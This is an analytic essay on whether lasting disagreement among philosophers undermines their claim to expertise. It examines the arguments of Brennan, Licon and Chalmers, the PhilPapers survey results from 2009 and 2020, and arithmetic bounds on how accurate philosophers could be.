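# Lack of Convergence in Philosophy as Evidence Against Philosophical Expertise

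## The argument from disagreement against philosophical expertise

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether there is a god, whether people have free will, how the mind relates to the body and what makes an action right, and they still disagree. Some of them take this as evidence against their own expertise. They reason that if philosophical methods worked, philosophers would agree more by now. Since they do not, the methods probably fail to find true answers, and the people who use them are not experts on the questions they study.

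Peter van Inwagen (2004) compared philosophy with physics. He conceded that the frontier of particle physics is as full of basic disagreement as philosophy is. But physicists have a large stock of settled theory and accurate measurement behind that frontier, and he thought philosophers have nothing like it: "The cutting edge of philosophy, however, is pretty much the whole of it." David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, starts from this passage and makes the comparison more precise. He defines a field's big questions as those its members would list as the most important at a given time, and convergence as the increase, over some period, in the share of members who give the same answer. He claims that philosophers have converged far less on their big questions than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have on theirs.

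### The steps of the argument

Low convergence is only a starting point. To get from there to a conclusion about expertise takes several moves:

1. Philosophers disagree widely about the big questions, and the disagreement lasts.
2. The philosophers who disagree have the same evidence and comparable ability.
3. So the methods of philosophy lead able, well-informed people to incompatible answers.
4. So those methods are unreliable.
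5. So philosophers are not experts on the big questions.

Jason Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, used disagreement to argue only that philosophy is unreliable. Jimmy Alfonso Licon (2012), in *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise*, extended the reasoning to philosophical expertise.

Surveys are relevant to step 1 because they measure how far philosophers agree. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers uses, only one position on any of thirty questions had more than 80 percent support. A single survey cannot show that disagreement lasts, so the historical record is also needed. That record complicates the sceptic's case, because physics and psychology were once parts of philosophy, and some philosophical questions became part of those fields when they separated. Someone who credits philosophers with the answers to those questions will think that step 1 describes only the questions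 that remained in philosophy.

Step 2 says that the disputants are epistemic peers, people equal in evidence, ability and care on the question at issue. Free will is a good example. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Van Inwagen defends incompatibilism with his Consequence Argument, which is roughly that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws and the remote past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. He calls David Lewis's reply "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism", and the reviewer of his *Thinking about Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this judgement and agrees with it. Van Inwagen still thinks Lewis was wrong,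 though it is hard to say what either man had missed.

Theories of how equals should respond to disagreement bear on this step, and so does psychology. Julia Smith's *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (2024) reviews experiments on myside bias, the tendency to gather and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, and reports that intelligence does not protect against it. This finding weakens step 2, since two brilliant people who have read the same papers may not handle the evidence equally well. It also supports step 4, because a method is unreliable when used by people whose biases prevent them from using it properly.

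Step 3 follows almost immediately, since at most one of several incompatible answers can be true. The only way to resist this step is to deny that the answers are incompatible. Chalmers suspects that philosophers who argue about free will partly talk past each other, though he thinks a real dispute often remains after they clarify their terms.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Reliability is how often a method, or a person using it, arrives at true answers, and nobody can check this directly where the true answers are in dispute. Licon imagines twenty calculators doing a series of sums, with nineteen of them agreeing on every one. We would conclude that the nineteen probably work and the other is broken. He infers that reliable sources should mostly agree, but philosophers do not.

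Two people who are each right on 90 percent of questions must give the same answer on at least 80 percent of them, but two people who are each right on 51 percent might agree on as few as 2 percent. Widespread disagreement among philosophers therefore rules out that nearly all of them are highly reliable, but they could still be modestly reliable despite a good deal of disagreement. One can calculate how reliable they could be from the way they split on particular questions.

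Dustin Olson, in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, describes the step from disagreement to unreliability as an inference to the best explanation: philosophers disagree systematically because at least some of them, potentially all, are unreliable, and since nobody knows which, each should doubt their own reliability. Olson rejects the argument. It is weakest in moving from "some" to "all", because a reliable minority would produce the same pattern of disagreement. Licon admits this possibility in a footnote but calls it highly implausible without giving an argument. *Unreliable Philosophy* (2012), a blog post responding to Brennan, raises a related doubt about whether philosophy as a whole is the right thing to rate for reliability. The doubt seems fair, since a single rating averages formal logic, where Brennan himself allows that there may be less disagreement, with the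 theory of consciousness.

Comparison with other fields bears on step 5. If economists or doctors disagree a great deal about the hardest questions in their fields and are still experts, then disagreement alone cannot disqualify philosophers. Van Inwagen's concession about particle physics already suggests this.

One objection to the argument is that it refutes itself, since it is philosophy and nobody should trust it if philosophy is unreliable. Brennan answers that philosophical methods may work on a small set of questions, just large enough to give the sceptic some probability theory, a notion of a peer and a notion of reliability. Licon concedes more. He grants that if he claimed to know his conclusion, he would be no better placed than other philosophers, and says that he appeals only to what his readers are already inclined to believe. His argument therefore gives readers without those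 inclinations no reason to accept its conclusion. Brennan's answer is better, but it requires the sceptic to say which questions are exempt and why.

### What makes someone an expert

Step 5 depends on what the word "expert" means. On the account in Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. A person can be widely believed to be an expert without being one. Goldman also requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs, so someone who merely avoids a few of the many false beliefs that nearly everyone holds about a subject is not an expert. An expert must also have the skill to work out true answers to new questions.

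Two different standards sit inside this definition. Comparative expertise is being right more often than people outside the field, even if one is still mostly wrong. Absolute expertise is holding mostly true beliefs on the field's questions. (Goldman's own threshold is vaguer than "mostly".)

Disagreement among philosophers is evidence against absolute expertise. It is very weak evidence about comparative expertise, because the way philosophers split doesn't show how often laypeople are right. Brennan allows that philosophers may be twice as likely as other people to have true answers. If an untrained person has a one in ten chance of holding the right theory of consciousness and a philosopher has a two in ten chance, the philosopher is probably wrong but is still the better person to ask.

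Licon divides expertise differently. He thinks philosophers have second-order expertise, which is knowledge of the positions, the arguments for and against them and the history of the debate. A specialist can explain with authority, for example, how Hobbes's account of human freedom relates to his account of sovereignty. But he thinks philosophers lack first-order expertise, which is knowledge of which position is true. Goldman draws a very similar distinction between a domain's primary questions, which its researchers chiefly want to answer, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in his strong sense knows a great deal about both, but he concedes a weak sense in which someone can be an expert on the secondary questions while being largely wrong on the primary ones. Philosophers are clearly experts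 in this weak sense, and the argument from disagreement gives no reason to deny it.

Licon also says there is no apparent reason to think philosophers have better access to philosophical truths than laypeople do. This denies comparative expertise, which his evidence does not establish. Apart from the disagreement itself, he points to how philosophers argue, noting that people do not generally adopt a philosophical belief because somebody else finds it intuitive. He also cites studies in which professors of ethics behaved no better than other professors, but a person can know what is right and fail to do it. And he grants that philosophers are especially good at telling whether an argument is good, so one would expect them to be right at least somewhat more often than people who lack that skill.

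### Progress, knowledge and deference

People who accept the argument from disagreement draw at least three conclusions from it, often without separating them: that philosophy makes no progress, that individual philosophers do not know the answers they defend, and that outsiders should not defer to philosophers. In *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, Annalisa Coliva and Louis Doulas distinguish two of the underlying problems. The problem of convergence is that a field whose members never come to agree seems to have no reliable way to reach the truth. The problem of peer disagreement concerns what a person should believe on learning that an equal disagrees. Solving one of these problems would not necessarily solve the other.

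The debate over free will shows how some of the three conclusions can be true without the others. In the 2009 survey, 59 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Suppose, for illustration, that compatibilism is true.

If 59 percent of philosophers had already been compatibilists in 1809, for the same good reasons as today, philosophers would have made no progress on free will since then by Chalmers's measure. But the compatibilists might have known the answer all along, and an outsider with some reason to trust majorities of philosophers would have done well to follow this one.

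Suppose support for compatibilism rises to 80 percent over the next century. That would be progress, and an outsider who had to bet on an answer should bet on compatibilism. But individual compatibilists might still not know that they are right. Conciliationism is the view that finding out that a peer disagrees should move one's confidence substantially towards the peer's. If it is true, each compatibilist should perhaps be about 80 percent confident, which is less than most people would call knowledge.

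Refusing to defer to philosophers can be justified even if philosophy makes progress and some philosophers have knowledge. Suppose support for a view rises from 20 to 40 percent because someone finds a sound argument for it, and those who understand the argument know its conclusion. An outsider who cannot follow the argument sees that most philosophers disagree, and she has no reason to side with the 40 percent.

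Chalmers holds one of these mixed positions. He thinks a good argument can give a person knowledge even when peers reject it, and says that no number of philosophers denying that consciousness exists would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. But he also thinks that a community that seriously disagrees does not collectively know the answer, and he finds it disappointing that philosophers lack collective knowledge on the big questions.

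### Insiders and outsiders

Brennan distinguishes two kinds of scepticism about philosophy. An insider sceptic thinks that even the best philosophers lack good reasons for their views and should become agnostic. An outsider sceptic may allow philosophers to keep their views, but thinks that someone with no philosophical opinions should not expect philosophy to give her true ones. Brennan defends only the outsider version. He imagines an agnostic who wants equally to gain true answers and to avoid false ones. He argues that she should take up philosophy only if it gives her a better than even chance of a true belief, and he thinks it does not, given how much philosophers disagree.

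Brennan then considers the reply that peers can reasonably disagree. Some epistemologists think a philosopher can rationally believe she is right while knowing that her peers reject her view. Brennan grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that it doesn't help the agnostic, who wants the truth and not just a justified belief.

This seems correct, but the result depends heavily on her caring exactly as much about avoiding error as about finding the truth. Someone who minds ignorance more than error would accept worse odds. And a judge who has to decide whether an offender deserved his punishment cannot stay agnostic about responsibility in practice. *Unreliable Philosophy* asks whether there is any better alternative to doing philosophy as well as one can, however unreliable that is. Comparative expertise is the kind that matters for people who must act, and outsider scepticism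 does not undermine it.

An outsider might instead hope to borrow an answer without studying the subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Most of these don't help her choose a view on free will. Compatibilists and incompatibilists both have eminent members with the same credentials. Goldman suggests that one side shows a sign of superior expertise if it always has a rebuttal and the other never does, but both sides have rebuttals here. More philosophers accept compatibilism, although Goldman warns that followers who merely repeat a leader's opinion add no weight to it. Philosophers have almost no track record on the big questions, because hardly any of their answers have later been checked. She is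 better off asking them about smaller matters on which they do agree, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, which almost all of them accept.

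## What surveys of philosophers found

The argument from disagreement begins with a claim about what philosophers believe. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, tested this claim by surveying professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Philosophers disagreed about most of the large questions, though in 2009 they agreed more than they had expected to. The surveys provide much weaker evidence about whether the disagreement is shrinking.

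### How the surveys worked

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed the regular faculty of 99 philosophy departments, and they reported the results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). Of these departments, 89 were doctoral departments in English-speaking countries rated at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks philosophy departments. The other ten, seven of them in continental Europe, seemed comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of the 1,972 faculty members, 931 (about 47 percent) completed the survey.

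The survey had 30 briefly worded multiple-choice questions, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, accept both answers, or reject both. They could also say that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they did not know the issue well enough.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report a larger survey, with 100 questions and 1,785 respondents. They invited 7,685 people, so the response rate was 23 percent. This time they did not limit the survey to leading departments. In six English-speaking countries, they invited regular faculty in any philosophy department that had at least four members and granted a bachelor's degree. In the rest of the world, they invited philosophers in similar departments who had published in English.

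Everyone in 2020 answered 40 main questions, the original 30 plus ten new ones. Each respondent also had to answer ten questions drawn at random from another 60, and could choose to answer the other 50. About half (925) answered all 100.

### What philosophers answered in 2020

Here are ten results from the main questions, ordered by the most popular answer's lead over the next one. Each percentage combines people who accept an answer with people who lean towards it.

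| Question | Most popular answer | Rival answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world: is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Non-sceptical realism (yes), 79.5% | Idealism (reality is mental), 6.6%; scepticism (we cannot know), 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Science: are successful theories roughly true, even about things nobody can observe? | Scientific realism (yes), 72.4% | Anti-realism, 15.0% | 12.8% |
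| God | Atheism, 66.9% | Theism, 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Free will | Compatibilism, 59.2% | Libertarianism (we have free will and determinism is false), 18.8%; no free will, 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Meta-ethics: are there moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks? | Moral realism (yes), 62.1% | Anti-realism, 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Mind: is the mind entirely physical? | Physicalism (yes), 51.9% | Non-physicalism, 32.1% | 15.9% |
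| Newcomb's problem: a very reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a second, smaller prize behind. Do you take one box or both? | Two boxes, 39.0% | One box, 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Normative ethics: what makes acts right? | Virtue ethics (good character), 37.0% | Deontology (duties and rights), 32.1%; consequentialism (good outcomes), 30.6% | 18.2% |
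| Abstract objects: do things like numbers exist? | Nominalism (no), 41.9% | Platonism (yes), 38.4% | 19.7% |
| Moral motivation: does judging an act right give you some motive to do it? | Internalism (yes), 41.0% | Externalism (only with a further desire), 39.3% | 22.0% |

The rows can add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could endorse several answers. This matters most in normative ethics, where 15 percent combined theories, while 25.0 percent endorsed only virtue ethics, 21.4 percent only consequentialism and 19.7 percent only deontology.

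One of the 40 main questions asked which methods are useful and let respondents choose several. On 23 of the other 39, more than half the respondents favoured one answer, but only four answers had more than 70 percent support and none reached 80 percent. Philosophers therefore tend to prefer some answers over others but are far from consensus. They can also agree less than is commonly assumed on narrower points. For example, 23.6 percent accept or lean towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which many textbooks treat as refuted.

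These percentages exclude respondents who skipped a question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. This hardly matters for the questions on God or free will, but it excludes about 40 percent of respondents on Newcomb's problem. Counting them, 23.4 percent of respondents favour two boxes and 18.7 percent favour one. The even split therefore does not represent the view of the whole profession, since most respondents did not choose a side.

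Accepting a view is also a much stronger commitment than leaning towards it. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, 34.8 percent of respondents accepted compatibilism and another 24.3 percent leaned towards it. In normative ethics, about a quarter of respondents accepted one of the three theories outright. Atheism was unusual, with 61.9 percent accepting it and 11.0 percent leaning towards it.

This weakens the idea that philosophical disagreement consists of equally able people confidently contradicting each other, since many respondents already seem to hold their views tentatively. But it does little to show that philosophers have expertise, because someone who leans towards a theory without being sure of it is not in a position to tell an outsider that it is true.

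### Specialists

If philosophers have expertise, specialists on a question should have more of it than their colleagues. In 2009, the answers of specialists and non-specialists differed by 9.31 percentage points on average, excluding those who chose "other". The largest differences in 2020 were in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. In the same field, 74 percent of specialists thought that a designer explains why the constants of physics permit life, compared with 13 percent of other philosophers.

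Somebody who always trusted specialists would therefore conclude that God probably exists. But people who already believe in God may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, so the specialists' opinion may partly reflect who chose the subject. The surveys cannot separate this selection effect from the effect of studying the arguments. Study more plausibly explains why decision theorists prefer taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since few people arrive at university with a firm view on it, but the surveys do not settle that either.

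Specialists were also more likely to reject the options offered, doing so 15.4 percent of the time in 2009, compared with 12.2 percent for non-specialists. When asked whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, 38.8 percent of specialists rejected the options.

### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The headline results of the 2009 and 2020 surveys are not comparable. The 2020 survey covered a much wider range of departments, made it easier to endorse several answers, and excluded people unfamiliar with a question from its percentages, whereas the 2009 results counted them under "other". The share of respondents who endorsed atheism fell from 72.8 percent in 2009 to 66.9 percent in 2020, but this doesn't show that philosophers are becoming more religious.

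To compare the 2020 survey with the 2009 one more fairly, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments in 2020 using criteria similar to those of 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers in them, 648 responded. For both years, they counted respondents toward an answer only if they endorsed that answer alone, and put everyone else under "other." On this basis, the share endorsing atheism rose from 72.8 to 74.2 percent, and the share endorsing theism fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent.

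They measure change by an answer's "swing", which is its relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. Relative strength is the share of people who chose the answer minus the average share across all the answers offered for that question.

On free will, for example, the 2009 shares were 59.1 percent for compatibilism, 13.7 for libertarianism and 12.2 for no free will. The average was 28.3, so compatibilism's relative strength, which is its share minus the average, was 30.8. In 2020 the shares were 62.8, 12.8 and 10.0, with an average of 28.5, so its relative strength was 34.3, a swing of 3.5 points toward compatibilism.

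Subtracting the average change keeps a general drift into "other" from counting as a move against any particular answer, but it can also make an answer look as if it is gaining when it is not. One question in the survey is whether laws of nature are just regularities in what happens, a view that goes back to David Hume. The share of people choosing the Humean answer went from 24.7 to 24.4 percent, but the swing towards it was 4.3 points because the non-Humean answer lost 8.8 points, nearly all of them to "other".

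The largest swing on any question was 7.5 points against invariantism, the view that the standard for counting as knowing something is the same whatever the conversational context. The second largest was 6.7 points towards non-classical logic. Again, most of the swing came from a fall in support for one view, as classical logic dropped from 51.6 to 39.8 percent while non-classical logic gained only 1.6 points.

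Between 2009 and 2020, there was no general movement towards the majority view. On 13 questions opinion moved towards the answer that had led in 2009, and on 16 it moved away. Support for compatibilism, moral realism and a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) rose by between three and four points each, while support for the most popular theory of truth fell by 6.4. The leading answer changed on two questions. One was moral motivation, where externalism overtook internalism in the comparable departments, although internalism was narrowly ahead in the wider 2020 population.

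### The same people twice

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of philosophers who responded in both years. Most of the swings in this group were under 2 points. The largest was 5.9 points, towards not switching in the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bourget and Chalmers think these results tend to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

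That may be right, but small swings are not very good evidence for it, because swing is a net figure. If 10 percent of philosophers moved from physicalism to non-physicalism and another 10 percent moved the other way, the swing would be zero, even though a fifth had changed their minds. To know how often individuals change their views, one would need the share who gave a different answer the second time.

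The comparison is more useful for showing where change in the profession comes from. Departments moved 4.3 points towards accepting a priori knowledge, but the people who answered twice moved 1.5 points away from it, so the rise must have come mostly from people who answered in only one of the two years. Many positions that gained more among departments than among people who answered twice are more popular with younger philosophers, so part of the change probably comes from new hires replacing retirees.

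This is one reason eleven years is too short to measure convergence. If opinion in a field changes mostly as people retire, and a career lasts about forty years, only a little over a quarter of the field is replaced in eleven years.

If the 931 respondents in 2009 and the 648 in 2020 were random samples from a large population, chance alone could also make an answer near 50 percent differ by about 5 points between the surveys. The true margin is somewhat smaller, because the samples overlap and cover a good part of a small population. But the response rate in the comparable group fell from 47 to 27 percent, and a change in who replies could easily produce a shift of 3 or 4 points.

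Real convergence might well be so slow that it is hard to tell from noise over any eleven-year period. If the 3.7-point rise in compatibilism was genuine and continued at the same rate, support would reach 80 percent a little after 2070, and most people would call that convergence. The surveys rule out rapid convergence on these questions during one decade, which few people expected, but they don't show whether philosophers are converging more slowly.

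Later surveys would help, but PhilPapers still lists the 2020 survey as its most recent. Yaden and Anderson replicated and extended the 2009 survey to study how philosophers' opinions relate to their psychological traits, but they published the study in 2021, so it adds no later data point.

### What philosophers think of their own field

The 2020 survey asked how much philosophical progress there is, and 3.8 percent of respondents answered "none", 46.6 percent "a little" and 41.7 percent "a lot". Asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 3.6 percent answered "none", 32.5 percent "a little" and 56.2 percent "a lot". Very few respondents, then, accepted the most pessimistic conclusions that people draw from disagreement among philosophers.

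More respondents see a lot of knowledge in philosophy than see a lot of progress. Everyone was asked about progress, whereas many of the people who answered the knowledge question had volunteered for extra questions, but the gap is almost as wide among respondents who had to answer the knowledge question. A philosopher could consistently give both answers if she thinks that philosophers have known much of what they know for a long time, or that individuals know a good deal that the profession as a whole does not accept. The second view is close to Chalmers's own position, and it fits with the finding that 70.2 percent of respondents think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

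I think a sceptic could fairly say that outsiders should not make much of this, because people who thought philosophy achieved nothing would be less likely to become professors of it or to answer a survey about it. The wording is also vague. It does not specify how much progress counts as "a lot", and respondents could have had in mind either clearer questions or true answers. The sceptic is only challenging the claim that philosophers reach true answers.

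### How well philosophers know each other's views

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran the Metasurvey, in which participants predicted how the target group would answer. According to PhilPapers, 727 people took part, 438 of whom were professional philosophers or had doctorates. The main results come from 216 members of the target group.

The philosophers predicted their colleagues' views poorly. After removing the "other" answers, which nearly everyone underestimated, Bourget and Chalmers found an average error of 14.79 percentage points. On a question with two answers, that is about the difference between an even split and a split of 65 to 35. On four questions, the group predicted the wrong leading answer. For example, they estimated on average that 67.7 percent of their colleagues were subjectivists about aesthetic value, when the true figure was 45.7 percent.

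More often, philosophers got the leader right and underestimated its lead:

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share, without "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false | 60.1% | 79.5% |
| Some truths hold purely because of what words mean | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Compatibilism | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |

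Part of this underestimate could come from how guesses average out. If the true figure is 90 percent, a guess can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low, so scattered guesses tend to average below the truth. This cannot explain why philosophers expected an even split when 70 percent held the same view, or why they sometimes misjudged which view was most popular.

Given the Metasurvey results, philosophers who became sceptical because their colleagues seemed hopelessly divided were probably overestimating the division, at least on the majority views in the survey. Conciliationists also need to know what their peers believe, and many philosophers evidently did not. PhilPapers (2020) planned no new Metasurvey for the second survey because the first survey's results had become well known, so there is no evidence on whether philosophers have since become better at predicting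 each other's views.

### Limits of the surveys

A multiple-choice survey can only record positions that fit its options. An essay in the magazine The Point objects that much of the best philosophical work challenges the questions instead of answering them. One of its examples is Cora Diamond's paper on eating meat, in which she argues that the usual arguments against eating animals misunderstand what is at stake. A survey that asks whether eating animals is permissible has no obvious option for her main point. The essay calls this "snap-to-grid thinking".

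The surveys give the objection some support, since specialists rejected the standard options more often than other respondents did. Bourget and Chalmers allowed for it by including replies such as "the question is too unclear to answer". But it isn't clear that the objection helps philosophers against the sceptic. If a traditional question is confused, the disagreement over its answers is less serious than it looks, but the many philosophers who chose an answer all made a mistake.

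The order of questions can also affect answers. On the trolley problem, the share who would switch differed by about 12 points depending on whether respondents had already seen a similar case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. This effect seems exceptional, since Bourget and Chalmers tested every pair of questions, 9,900 comparisons in all, and found only one other order effect that was about as unlikely to be due to chance.

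The respondents are mostly analytic philosophers working in English. Of the 1,785 respondents in 2020, 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition and 113 in the continental tradition, which descends from thinkers such as Hegel and Heidegger. The United States was the workplace of 1,004. Neither survey included questions from non-Western traditions, because too few of the target group would have been familiar with them. If anything, the surveys should understate disagreement among philosophers worldwide, since they mostly compare people with similar training.

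People also chose whether to respond. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented in the 2020 survey by about half, and women were underrepresented by about a quarter. Correcting for gender and specialism moved relatively few results by more than 3 percentage points. The largest correction, of almost 10 points, was to the share who think true contradictions are impossible. Such corrections work only for characteristics the researchers know about, and there is no record of other characteristics, such as how confident the non-respondents were.

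The choice of survey questions matters most to the argument from disagreement. For their 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers aimed for topics that analytic philosophers widely discuss. Philosophers seldom go on discussing something they agree about, so such topics will naturally produce disagreement. The planning document for the 2020 survey has a long list of rejected questions, including whether knowing something entails believing it. I expect more agreement on that question than on free will.

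A survey made up of questions like some of the additional ones from 2020 would have made philosophers look fairly united. Asked which beings are conscious, 95.1 percent of respondents included adult humans and 89.1 percent ruled out particles. Asked about abortion in the first three months, 81.7 percent thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances.

This is not a serious problem for Chalmers's comparison with the sciences, because he is asking about the big questions, and most philosophers would include free will, God, the mind and the basis of morality among them. But sceptics often conclude more broadly that philosophers are not experts in philosophy, and 30 questions chosen from among the most discussed cannot support a claim about the rest of the subject.

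## What the survey splits imply about accuracy

If the answers to a question are mutually exclusive, at most one is true, so the share of people who are right cannot exceed the share who hold the most popular answer. We can therefore calculate an upper limit on philosophers' accuracy without knowing which answer is true.

In normative ethics, *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 25.0 percent of respondents chose virtue ethics alone, 21.4 percent consequentialism alone, and 19.7 percent deontology alone, for a total of 66.1 percent. If virtue ethics is true, 38 percent of those who chose a single theory (25.0 of 66.1) are right. The figure is 32 percent if consequentialism is true and 30 percent if deontology is true. So at least 62 percent of the philosophers who chose one theory chose a false one.

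Here is the same calculation for other questions in the 2020 survey. The percentages are shares of the people who took a side.

| Question | Views on offer | Right if the most popular view is true | Right if the least popular view is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a god? | 2 | 78% | 22% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Free will | 3 | 66% | 13% |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | 2 | 62% | 38% |
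| What is consciousness? | 5 | 42% | 5% |
| What makes acts right? | 3 | 38% | 30% |
| What is the nature of morality? | 5 | 34% | 5% |

The last column is not a true minimum, because nobody is right if the true view is missing from the list.

The ceiling on accuracy depends heavily on how finely a question divides the possible views. It is 62 percent on whether the mind is entirely physical, but only 42 percent on which theory of consciousness is correct, where philosophers are split among five theories. Physicalists agree that the mind is physical but disagree about how. A philosopher might therefore have a fair chance of being right about the general picture but a poor chance on the details.

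The ceiling on accuracy averages about 63 percent over the 37 main questions that are not about philosophy's own aims, methods or progress. Philosophers who take sides could therefore have absolute expertise on these questions, meaning mostly true beliefs, but only by a modest margin and only if the most popular answer is usually true.

### Brennan's one-in-ten chance

Brennan uses a split like this to estimate a newcomer's chance of finding the truth. He supposes that there are ten theories of consciousness and that a tenth of the American Philosophical Association accepts each. He also assumes that the members are all epistemic peers and that everyone who studies the subject ends up accepting one of the ten. An agnostic who takes up the subject has no reason to think she will do better than the philosophers already studying it, so her chance of reaching the true theory is about one in ten.

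Brennan compares his agnostic to one of several thousand travellers who all want to go to São Paulo and who between them board every flight out of Dallas-Fort Worth, without knowing where any of the flights is going. A few hundred land in São Paulo. Philosophers are worse off, because travellers can find out where they have landed. The agnostic needs better than even odds, and one in ten is far below that.

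The accuracy ceilings set by the actual survey splits support him on questions with many competing answers. On consciousness and normative ethics, a newcomer who joins each camp at the same rate as today's philosophers will more likely be wrong than right, even if the most popular theory is true.

On two-sided questions, by contrast, the split doesn't show whether most philosophers who took a side are right. If physicalism is true, 62 percent of them are right and the newcomer passes Brennan's test, but if it is false, 38 percent are right and she fails. The most popular answer has less than half of the single-answer votes on only about four of the 39 main questions: normative ethics, the meaning of life, the aim of philosophy, and whether there could be "zombies", creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. On the rest, the numbers don't show that most philosophers who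 took a side are wrong.

Brennan suggests that an outsider might treat each theory as likely to be true in proportion to how many good philosophers accept it. If a newcomer who studies philosophy is also as likely to adopt each theory as philosophers are to accept it, her chance of being right is the sum of the squares of the shares. For physicalism and its denial this is 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53 percent, and for the three theories in normative ethics it is 34 percent. With two views the sum is always at least 50 percent, so on Brennan's assumption she does at least as well as a coin toss. If she skipped the course and adopted the survey's majority view on physicalism, the same assumption would give her a 62 percent chance of being right.

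Brennan admits that newcomers do not adopt theories at random. A Christian who takes up philosophy is more likely than an atheist to become a moral realist, and a graduate student at Harvard is more likely than one at the Australian National University to become a Kantian. He uses chance as a stand-in for whatever process actually determines their beliefs. In a note he concedes that an agnostic with no prior commitments might turn out to be more reliable than everyone else, which would defeat the argument for the person he describes. He leaves this as an empirical question.

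He also considers the reply that philosophers at least refute false theories. If the number of possible theories is infinite, a few thousand refutations may not bring anyone closer to the truth. If it is finite, refutations help, but even refuting eight of Brennan's ten theories would leave the other two with an even chance each of being true, and he requires better than even. He adds that this kind of progress gives people a reason to build and attack theories without giving them a reason to believe any particular one.

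Another reply is that philosophers have not yet found the right method. Brennan points out that Hobbes hoped to get agreement from clear definitions, Hume from empirical methods and Kant from exposing an assumption that both sides of an old debate shared, but none of them succeeded. After 2,500 years he finds the hope implausible. This argument is weaker than his arithmetic, since he also says that the natural sciences began to progress only when their methods changed, and a sceptic in 1500 could have made the same complaint about physics.

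### Disbelieving every view

Brennan's agnostic declines to form an opinion. Mark Walker (2023), in *Outlines of Skeptical-Dogmatism*, goes further and recommends disbelieving all the rival views. On political morality, for example, that means disbelieving libertarianism, conservatism, socialism, liberalism and any alternative to them. Similarly, if a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, you should think of each door that the prize is probably not there, even though you know you will be wrong about one of them.

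The abstract of an earlier paper of his, listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, claims that people who do this in disputes with three or more rival views have a higher ratio of true to false beliefs than the average philosopher. The claim rests on a way of scoring attitudes. Give one point for each correct attitude, which means believing a true view or disbelieving a false one. Take away 1.1 points for each incorrect attitude, so that error counts for slightly more than truth. Suspending judgement scores nothing. With three rival views, one of them true, the scores are:

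- Someone who disbelieves all three is right about two and wrong about one, and scores 2 − 1.1 = 0.9.
- Someone who believes the true view and disbelieves the others scores 3.
- Someone who believes a false view is wrong about it, wrong to disbelieve the true one and right about the third, and scores 1 − 2.2 = −1.2.

If the profession splits evenly, the average score is (3 − 1.2 − 1.2) / 3 = 0.2, well below the sceptic's 0.9. The actual split in normative ethics is more favourable to the believers, but they average only about 0.39 even if virtue ethics is true.

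Walker's argument allows penalties other than 1.1. If truth and error are weighted equally and the most popular theory in 2009 (deontology) is true, that year's figures give believers an average score of 0.53 and the sceptic a score of 1.

Whether the believer or the sceptic does better doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. They have the same attitude to every view except the one the believer accepts. If that view is true, she beats the sceptic by the value of a correct attitude plus the penalty for an incorrect one, and if it is false, she loses by the same amount. So the sceptic wins whenever fewer than half of the believers hold the true view, however many rivals there are. This is the same 50 percent threshold as Brennan's, so the two arguments succeed and fail on the same questions. Where one view has a majority, as physicalism does, the believers win if the majority is right.

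The penalty does matter when the choice is between disbelieving every view and suspending judgement. With three rivals, disbelieving all of them scores 2 minus the penalty, so suspending judgement does better if the penalty for an error is more than twice the value of a truth. *Suspension of Judgment as a Doxastic Default* (Satta 2025) defends suspension against Walker. Arithmetic alone will not settle that dispute, which depends on how bad it is to be wrong.

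The sceptic does better if the list of views is incomplete and worse if the views overlap. If the truth is a fourth theory that nobody has thought of, the sceptic is right about all three and scores 3, while every believer scores 0.9. If all three theories are somehow true together, the sceptic scores −3.3, and someone who accepts just one scores −1.2.

### Combined views

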